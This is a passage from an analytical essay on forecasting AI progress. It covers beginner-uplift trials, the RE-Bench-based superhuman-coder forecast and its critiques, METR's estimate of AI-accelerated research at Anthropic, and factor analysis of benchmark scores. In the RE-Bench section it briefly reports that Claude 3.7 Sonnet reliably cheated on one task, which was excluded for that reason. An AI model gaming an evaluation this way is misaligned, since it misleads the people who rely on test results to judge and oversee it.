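Another reason hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than people thought is that more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher. This was supposed to depend on experience passed from teacher to student. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on beginners' lack of laboratory experience. Still, very few participants completed all three core tasks, which is evidence that inexperience matters, at least over eight weeks.

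According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes in the transcripts, and cope better with badly written questions. So the gap between the models' test scores and the quality of their advice has narrowed. It is less clear that the gap between test scores and what beginners achieve has narrowed too, because by November 2026 nobody had yet run a laboratory trial with these newer models. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They had been much too optimistic the first time and may now have overcorrected, since they made these forecasts before anyone had shown how much of the failure was due to bad advice.

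### The model or the pairing

In the Oxford trial, the main source of errors depended on the task. The models alone failed to name a relevant condition only 5% of the time, while people using them failed more than 65% of the time, so nearly all of the users' failures arose in their exchanges with the models. Choosing the level of care, such as whether to call an ambulance, is usually more urgent for a patient than naming the disease. On that task, the models alone were wrong 44% of the time and people using them about 56% of the time, so most of the errors would have remained even with perfect communication.

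Of the people in the AI group who requested laboratory materials for the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, 48 did not complete it. In their last attempt, 31 of them had the wrong plan, and the other 17 had a workable plan that they failed to carry out. Bad advice could therefore account for up to about two thirds of these failures. The share is probably lower, because some of the 31 would have failed in the laboratory even with a workable plan, and some got bad advice because they asked a poor question.

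Neither trial had a group that could message a human expert instead of a chatbot. A good doctor answering by text would probably have asked about missing symptoms and insisted on the ambulance, but some people might still have ignored the advice. A virologist limited to text would have struggled to teach somebody to handle cells. If people with an expert's help had done just as badly, the results would be weak evidence against the models. A future trial with such a group would show how much of the remaining shortfall is due to AI and how much to the difficulty of helping a beginner from a distance.

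## RE-Bench and the forecast of when AI could replace programmers

The virologists who overestimated how much AI would help beginners had no detailed method for predicting practical results from test scores. In April 2025, another group of forecasters devised one for AI research. They picked a hard test, RE-Bench, assumed that models would soon beat almost every human expert at it, and estimated how much more progress AI would need to replace the programmers at a leading AI company. Their estimates ranged from under three to more than six years of progress at the 2024 pace.

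*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) came out with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work within three years. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, wrote the scenario. The forecast gives estimates from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project; Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR; and forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

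### Eight hours of AI research

METR's RE-Bench has seven tasks like those engineers do at AI companies. One is to speed up a small program that runs on AI chips, and another is to train an old language model to answer questions. Each task begins with code that works badly or slowly. A program scores every improved version, and the solver can check the score at any time. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a good solution that the test's designers wrote.

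The typical human expert scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best model in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. The forecasters considered this fair because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. The forecasters left out two of the seven tasks, one because it was too easy to solve by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

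Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation of RE-Bench as an average score of 1.5, at no more than the cost of paying a person to do the same work. Only about one human attempt in twenty scores that high, and they thought it was roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. Even so, they did not expect that a model at this level could replace an engineer. They thought it would sometimes finish several hours of work with little help, but would need a lot of supervision on real tasks that take a person eight hours.

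An S-shaped curve through the best scores to date reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then chose their own ranges, each with an 80% chance of containing the true date. Jurkovic's range was August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch used a range from September 2025 to January 2031.

### Seven gaps

The forecasters tried to predict when a company would have a "superhuman coder", which they defined as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The AI does not have to decide which research is worth doing.

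The forecasters listed seven ways in which a model that had saturated RE-Bench would fall short of this, and arranged them as a series of milestones. A model reaches the first when it can complete projects that take a person about a month, given clear instructions and automated tests to check its work. To reach the second, it has to do the same in a codebase of more than 500,000 lines. For the third, it has to work without the tests and from only a vague description of the goal. Later milestones add several projects that depend on each other, the particular work of an AI company, and the required speed and low cost. The last allows for anything the forecasters had overlooked.

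The table gives their median estimates of the time needed to cross each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (longer tasks) | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
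| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the sum of several medians is usually not the median of the sum. Suppose that two gaps are each equally likely to take one, three or nine months. Each has a median of three months, so the medians add up to six. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months, so the median total is 10. It is higher because one long gap makes the total long even when the other gap is short.

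The forecasters' gap estimates are lopsided in the same way. Lifland's 80% range for working without feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6. If all the gaps were certain to be long or short together, their medians would add up to the median total. The forecasters assumed a strong but imperfect link between the gaps, so the median total is somewhat higher than the figure in the bottom row.

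They then allowed for AI speeding up its own development. They treated half of AI progress as coming from better methods and half from more computing, and assumed that AI would speed up only the first half. If research on methods goes at a times its 2024 pace, overall progress goes at

pace = (a + 1) / 2

In Lifland's middle estimates, *a* is about 1.17 when a model saturates RE-Bench and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives, so the overall pace rises from about 1.1 to 4.75. If *a* grows by a constant percentage with each month's worth of progress, 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 rate take about 22 calendar months. After some smaller adjustments, the simulations gave median dates of 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Allowing for events outside the model, such as a recession or a war, moved the medians to 2028, 2030 and 2033.

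### Time horizon

The largest gap for Lifland and Jurkovic concerns a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. To measure it, METR pays people to do a set of mostly programming tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Models' 50% horizons were typically about five times as long as their 80% horizons.

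In METR's data, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since the start of 2024. Lifland guessed that a model that saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of two or three hours, and that the first milestone needed roughly 90 hours. That increase takes about five doublings, or 15 months at Lifland's middle estimate of three months per doubling, which is close to the 18 months that the full simulation gave.

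A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a model with a 14-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes. The people who set the human times were competent but new to each project, and METR found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix problems in METR's code. METR also counts only successful attempts, so if one person in 10,000 can do a task and that person takes an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. Using the human testers' success rates, Lifland and Jurkovic found that the testers themselves had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

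This makes it hard to say what horizon would be enough to replace a programmer. In a simpler forecast that skipped RE-Bench and used only METR's trend, Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years. How much this disagreement matters depends on the shape of the trend. The forecasters gave a 40–45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and leaves out any help from AI.

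| Time horizon needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's requirement delays the result by more than two years compared with Jurkovic's. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the delay is only eight months, because even infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

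### Objections to the model

The forecast's curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts, so even a model with a time horizon of a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder within four years. A computational physicist who worked through the forecast's code thought this was absurd. Several other curves fit METR's eleven data points about equally well and give completely different dates.

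Lifland's defence is that the horizon must eventually become infinite, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no length at which it starts to fail. The horizon can become infinite in finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. Lifland also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while 100-year and 500-year tasks require much the same ones, such as planning and noticing mistakes. The critic replied that models learn from examples, which are far rarer for long tasks.

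Lifland's argument makes it plausible that the trend will eventually bend upward, but it doesn't establish when. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggests that somebody with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland agrees that this is unavoidable until people can settle on which trend to extrapolate and what its values mean.

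The physicist also found that RE-Bench hardly affected the result. The simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges rather than the S-shaped curve they had fitted to the scores, although Lifland said that the curve had informed those ranges. The curve also depended on the forecasters' assumption that scores would level off at about 2.0. When the ceiling was estimated from the data instead, the curve flattened out just above the scores models already had and never reached 1.5. This is a serious criticism of a method called "benchmarks and gaps", in which RE-Bench is the benchmark. It does less damage to the list of gaps, which doesn't depend on when saturation happens.

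The formula for AI's help with research also contained an error. It implied a much bigger speed-up since 2022 than the 3–30% Jurkovic believed had occurred. The AI Futures Project paid the critic $500 for finding this and other mistakes. Lifland revised the model in May 2025, partly to allow for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and published the new version in June. The revision moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to March 2030.

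The forecasters also answered the broader complaint that nobody should make important decisions with a model this speculative. They argued that people can't avoid such decisions, since somebody choosing whether to spend three years at law school is already assuming something about when AI will be able to do legal work, and that a rough model is better than intuition alone. That is a good reason to make the forecast, but a date that moves by 15 months after a few corrections isn't precise enough to distinguish one year from the next.

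FutureSearch accepted the method but estimated much larger gaps. According to Schwarz, who led its work on the forecast, the estimates differed because Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that models would adapt steadily to bigger codebases, as they had to longer tasks. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of problem, for which developers might first have to create artificial training examples.

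The biggest disagreement was over feedback. Models on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while the human experts checked about three times, and much of the models' success came from adjusting numbers until the score went up. A real project may have no score to check. Schwarz adds that developers will struggle to train a model for a task that takes a person six months in much less time than that, since it takes six months to find out whether an attempt worked.

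Jurkovic drew on METR's ratings of its tasks for "messiness", which partly reflects how little feedback they give. On tasks of under an hour, the best model in early 2025 did as well on the messier tasks as a model from 15 months earlier had done on the less messy ones. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. Jurkovic still estimated that closing the gap would take only three months, expecting that a model able to handle month-long projects would already have closed much of it. Lifland was less sure, and admitted to having been repeatedly surprised by how fast models improved on easily marked tasks and how little difference this made in practice.

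Another critic objected to listing gaps at all, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so each time machines acquire the listed ones, new ones turn up. The critic added that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. One of the forecasters replied that a superhuman coder would not need this ability much, and that AI could already do it to some extent. The forecaster accepted that chess had once misled people in the same way, but argued that earlier benchmarks had been much further from the real goal.

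The seventh gap is supposed to cover this problem. It makes up 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Judging by the history of AI benchmarks, even FutureSearch's allowance seems small.

### What the forecasters used instead of RE-Bench

RE-Bench dropped out of the forecasts before anyone could properly check the prediction about it. By the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, Lifland considered METR's whole set of time-horizon tasks, of which RE-Bench is a small part, "basically saturated". His assessment doesn't prove that a model had averaged 1.5 on the five tasks at an acceptable cost.

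Time horizons provide indirect evidence of when models reached saturation on RE-Bench. Lifland had guessed that a model that saturated RE-Bench would succeed at about 60% of eight-hour tasks. Filan, who worked at METR when the interview was recorded, gives 14 hours as METR's latest 50% horizon. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did in METR's earlier data, a model with that horizon should succeed at 60% of nine-hour tasks. So by mid-2026, models had probably reached roughly the level needed to saturate RE-Bench. That date is within Jurkovic's range and towards the early end of Lifland's.

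*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with what had happened by February 2026. Progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate that later data raised to about 75%. Time horizons had grown almost exactly on schedule, at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen more slowly than predicted. AI's effect on research speed was also behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting size.

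The forecasters had meanwhile chosen an easier target, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike a superhuman coder, it doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as the programmers. Forecasts for the two milestones are therefore not directly comparable, and a superhuman coder would come later.

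*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, still relied on time horizons for its forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The measure constrains the forecast only loosely, since one person's impression of a new model was enough to change the required horizon.

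By August the group wanted an alternative to time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives two reasons. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed widely about the shape of the trend. So the group added two other measures. One was AI companies' revenue, which at least shows that customers find the models worth paying for. The other, which the group preferred, was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

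Their simplest version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. The advantage of this method is that the goal has a clearer meaning. If AI makes a programmer 20 times as productive, the AI is doing nearly all the work.

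The forecast's weakness is its starting value. METR's trial with developers found uplifts of between 1.04 and 1.2, which are probably too low because people who benefit most from AI were reluctant to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. The formula gives 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and September 2027 with a starting value of 4. The doubling time of five months also relies on the same staff surveys. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people had answered and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

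The group was somewhat reassured that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But these measures are not very independent, since all three reflect the rapid improvement of coding agents over the same year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR gave the forecasters a more direct measurement, an estimate of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR.

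METR looked at Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or other companies' models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks. If the latter is true, Anthropic's real lead would be larger than the scores suggest.

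METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations.

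The result also concerns well-specified tasks, so a doubled rate of improvement on benchmarks need not mean a doubled rate on work where success is hard to define. But the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is evidence about real work. If models are making research at an AI company go much faster, they must be good at a substantial part of it.

Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. (80% of the extra pace of 0.9 is about 0.7.) This speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

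They now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", and all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, because it is reached roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows Lifland's median dates as the milestone changed.

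| Forecast made | Milestone | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Several simple methods supported the new date. Extrapolating the recent improvement in models' research taste (their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gave July or September 2027. Doing the same with the share of research tasks that Anthropic said it had automated gave late 2027, and using staff members' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group also reran its existing model and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those runs, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027.

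The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate of the company's progress. Keeping only the runs that match a single noisy estimate also selects the most extreme ones. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.3, as METR's figure for all developers would imply, the same procedure would give a later date. The forecasters warned that they had worked quickly and could not yet explain why their earlier model had been wrong. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the same report and judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

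METR's later work suggests that a new benchmark is unlikely to settle the question soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Tasks that take people weeks are expensive to build and to test on people, and models may master them before the benchmark is ready.

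### Which gaps were larger than expected

By the end of November 2026, no AI company had announced that it could do without its programmers, so nobody can yet say how long it takes to cross the gaps. If models reached the saturation level around the middle of the year, even Jurkovic's estimates would put a superhuman coder after November. It is still possible to see which gaps were closing.

The time horizon grew about as expected up to early 2026. In April Kokotajlo and Lifland put its doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, longer than the three months Lifland had assumed for the period after saturation. At that rate the five doublings would take 20 to 23 months instead of 15. METR's tasks are now too short to show whether the pace has changed.

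The need for specialised skills seems to have been a small obstacle, as all the forecasters predicted. If METR is right, Anthropic's models are useful on the company's own projects, which use unpublished methods. The evidence on large codebases is less clear. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, which would be surprising if it couldn't handle large codebases. But the measured benefit was smaller in the company's older code, where FutureSearch would have expected trouble.

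Lifland and Jurkovic seem to have underestimated the gap for working without feedback more than any other. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, and Claude Fable 5.2 didn't notice that the first version of its literature course was dull. In both cases the models did well on what they could check and worse on the rest, which is the problem Schwarz described. These cases don't confirm FutureSearch's figure of 18 months, since newer models have kept improving on such work.

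The later forecasts dropped the requirement for cost and speed, so there is little to compare with the estimates on those points. The company in He and colleagues' study paid far less for its main AI tool than for its programmers, but those programmers still had to direct and correct the work.

The largest surprise was how much AI helped before the gaps had closed. Lifland and Jurkovic expected research on methods to go 5–60% faster at saturation than in 2024, which would make overall progress at most 30% faster. METR's estimate implies that AI was making overall progress about 70% faster within months of when models probably saturated RE-Bench. In the formula for the pace of progress, a 70% speedup corresponds to research on methods going 2.4 times as fast. Lifland's original model reaches 2.4 only about a third of the way from saturation to a superhuman coder, with around 27 of the 42.5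 months of progress still to go. So even in the forecasters' own model, an AI can speed up research a great deal while it still lacks much of what it needs to replace a programmer.

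## Whether scores on different tests rise together

Researchers who compare scores on many benchmarks find that models that do well on one usually do well on the others. This is the best evidence against the view that the first system to pass a threshold is narrow. If a single broad ability explains most scores, a model that sets a record in mathematics is probably also ahead in programming, law and office work. The RE-Bench forecasters, by contrast, treated each missing ability as a separate gap for models to cross.

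### One number for a whole table

Suppose that five models take four tests and get these (invented) scores.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | Chess puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| B | 32 | 33 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| C | 41 | 47 | 58 | 34 | 45 |
| D | 49 | 56 | 72 | 43 | 55 |
| E | 63 | 64 | 80 | 53 | 65 |

The models come in the same order on every test. The overall average score is 45, and the average for law is 15 points above that, coding is level, maths is 4 below and chess is 11 below. Adding a test's difference to a model's own average gives a close estimate of the model's score on that test. Model B, for example, averages 35, so its estimated law score is 35 + 15 = 50, which is what it scored. Every estimate is within two points of the actual score, so a model's average captures nearly all of what distinguishes its scores on these tests from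 those of the other models.

The rule would fail for Deep Blue, which might score 100 on the chess puzzles and 0 on everything else. Its average would be 25, the same as model A's, and the rule would predict a chess score of 14.

Factor analysis looks for this kind of pattern in real scores. In its simplest form, it treats each score as

score = loading × factor + a part specific to the test

The factor is a number for each model that researchers can't observe directly, and the loading is how strongly scores on a test depend on it. A computer program finds the loadings that best explain the correlations between the tests, and researchers can add more factors if one isn't enough. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, and attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds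 the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the index's data and finds that the first component captures about half the variation. The weights it lists for that component are all positive and fairly even. A test of graduate-level science has a weight of 0.30, a code-editing test 0.29, a set of games 0.27 and the hardest part of FrontierMath 0.19.

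Many models had not taken every test, so the analysis estimated the missing scores from those of the most similar models. This could make the scores look more orderly than they are, but the index also fits the models' actual scores well.

The second component is much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. It is high for models that are good at operating a computer and carrying out long tasks but poor at interpreting video and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

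Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

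A year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so this weakness did not last. Anthropic may have improved a general ability, as in the deep world, or worked on mathematics directly, as in the contingent world. The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has worked on. A new record on a hard test should come with progress on those tasks in the deep world, but not necessarily in the contingent one.

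### Model size

The general factor might also reflect model size, since larger language models do better on almost any test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this using 4,395 openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each had taken 19 multiple-choice tests of skills such as detecting sarcasm and identifying the shape that drawing code produces.

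The average correlation between two tests was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, so size explains some of the agreement between tests but leaves much of it unexplained.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the tests. Kearns considers this factor largely a stand-in for model size. In a revised analysis, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

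Unlike the ordinary analysis, the revised one took account of model size and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the level of guesswork and again near 100%. Kearns emphasises size, but a version with only the curve produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. If a technical choice like this can turn one large ability into three, researchers should be careful about treating any of them as real.

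Kearns also checked how well a model's other scores predict its score on a test left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tests, he fitted the prediction to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tried it on the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components of the other scores and 1.16 using the revised factors. The difference between the last two methods could be due to chance, but both had lower error than size on every test. So a model's other scores contain information about its ability that its size does not, even when weaker models are used to predict the best ones.

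### Release dates and tests of paid work

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but they do publish release dates. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses these dates to study a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as it stood in July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks, including GDPval, are "economic" tests that stand in for paid work. Zhu asks whether these four measure anything that the other eight miss. The main analysis covers 96 entries with a score on every benchmark. A model run at two reasoning settings counts as two entries.

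Zhu fixed four hypotheses before looking at the scores.

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor carries more than half of the common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the first factor, and adjusting for date cuts its share by at least 15 points | 50.5%, and a cut of 14.9 points | First half only |
| After the adjustment, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | They do not | No |
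| Several factors predict an economic score better than one overall average does | They do for three of the four benchmarks | Yes |

The last two results are compatible because the prediction test is much easier to pass than the test for a separate economic factor. In the prediction test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and estimated it from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%, a small improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. A separate economic factor would have to stand out from the patterns that appear in random data, which is difficult with only 96 entries.

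The extra accuracy is not specific to paid work, since three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. It also depends on the prediction method. The simple average did better than three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the economic scores less well. Zhu never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, so one could help predict another.

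The main result still strongly supports the rival claim. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as they did with each other. A model's results on the other benchmarks would usually be enough to make a good guess at how it would compare with other models on GDPval.

### What a general factor leaves open

A high correlation between two tests means that models rank similarly on both, though they may score much higher on one than the other. Suppose the five invented models also attempt some freelance projects, and A to E complete 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of them. These results correlate perfectly with the models' averages on the other tests, and model E is the best at everything, but it still fails 95% of the projects. Similarly, scores on the Remote Labor Index rose as models improved on other tests, but stayed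 far below those on GDPval. A general factor is therefore good evidence that the first model to pass a test will be ahead of other models on other tasks, but much weaker evidence that it will match a skilled person on them.

The correlations also combine differences between old and new models with differences between models of the same age. In the selection model, where a score is general ability plus test-specific skill, *v* is the variance of that skill when general ability has a variance of 1. If general ability is all that two tests have in common, then

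correlation = 1 / (1 + v)

and Zhu's average of 0.79 gives a *v* of about 0.27. But the first model to pass a test is competing with models of about the same age, which differ less in general ability. Release date explains about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. Without that half, the same test-specific skill is about twice as large relative to general ability, so *v* is about 0.54. With this value, the first pass in the earlier example would come about a year before the general ability it seems to indicate, instead of 18 months. The figure is rough, and the true gap could be longer, because any skill that helps on most of these tests counts as general ability in this calculation.

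Developers also work on many tests at once. When Google released Gemini 3, it published the model's results on 19 benchmarks. A company that prepares for all of them will raise all the scores together, even if practice on one doesn't help with another.

Finally, factor analysis can only describe abilities that the benchmarks measure. Zhu left the leaderboard's only image benchmark out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of the twelve benchmarks measures keeping a client's trust or learning a job over several months, so these data can't reveal a factor for either.

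Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop looking for a single ability behind the scores. They found that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) did not necessarily prefer the models with higher scores on ARC-AGI. They recommend measuring generality directly, as a model's expected performance across the whole range of tasks people might give it.

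Averaging scores avoids any assumption about what causes them, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Dhar and colleagues point out that an average can also hide important differences. Two models may have the same average although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They suggest arranging tasks on a scale of difficulty and looking at how success declines as the tasks get harder. With language models, it matters whether the scale measures difficulty for people or for models, since a task that is trivial for a person may be hard for a model.

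### Tests written after a model was trained

As a better check, Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether its scores follow the general factor. The cleanest version would use tests written after a model's training has ended, because nobody could have trained the model on those questions or on others written to resemble them.

Such a study could work much like Kearns's prediction test. Researchers would give the new test to older models to learn how hard it is and how scores rise with general capability. They would then publish predicted scores for the newest models before testing them. If a model that had just set a record elsewhere did as well as predicted on many such tests, its record probably came from broad ability. If it repeatedly fell short, some of the record came from test-specific skill. Testing skilled people as well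 would show whether the model had reached human level or was only ahead of other models.

Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Also, the tests that attract the most attention tend to be those on which the best models do badly, so the well-known new tests will make models look less general than they are. ARC-AGI-3 has this problem, because its makers look for tasks that models can't do. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing the subjects before anyone knows how models do on them, and by publishing every result.

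### Four unlike tests

One way to require breadth is to make a single system pass several different tests. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised?* (2020) asks forecasters for the date of the first system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to
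- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick counted three of the four parts as met by February 2026. GPT-3 had passed the Winograd part, GPT-4 the SAT part and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the video game. Because these were three different models, their results do not show that one system meets the conditions. A newer language model could probably do all three, but someone would have to test it.

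The Metaculus question was still open in late October 2026. Its median forecast was April 2027 in September 2025, June 2028 in June 2026, and September 2027 in late October 2026. Over the year to October 2026, the median for a harder question about "general AI" moved from June 2033 to November 2030. Forecasters came to expect the stronger system much sooner, while their median for the weaker one ended only five months later than it started.

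The remaining condition may explain this, because AI companies have little reason to test their models on a forty-year-old game, even though one of those models had already finished *Pokémon FireRed*. In late October, Metaculus forecasters put about a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may have thought that a system could already meet the conditions but nobody had shown it, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

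The four tests also turned out to be more alike than they seemed in 2020. Three are mostly about language and reasoning, and one kind of system became good at all three within a few years. This gives some support to the rival claim, because people had expected those abilities to need separate methods. But none of the tests involves a long piece of work, and maps of all 24 rooms have been available for decades, so a model could use what it has read instead of exploring. Passing all four would be much better evidence of breadth than passing one, but it would leave most of a skilled person's abilities untested.

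### The argument that general AI already exists

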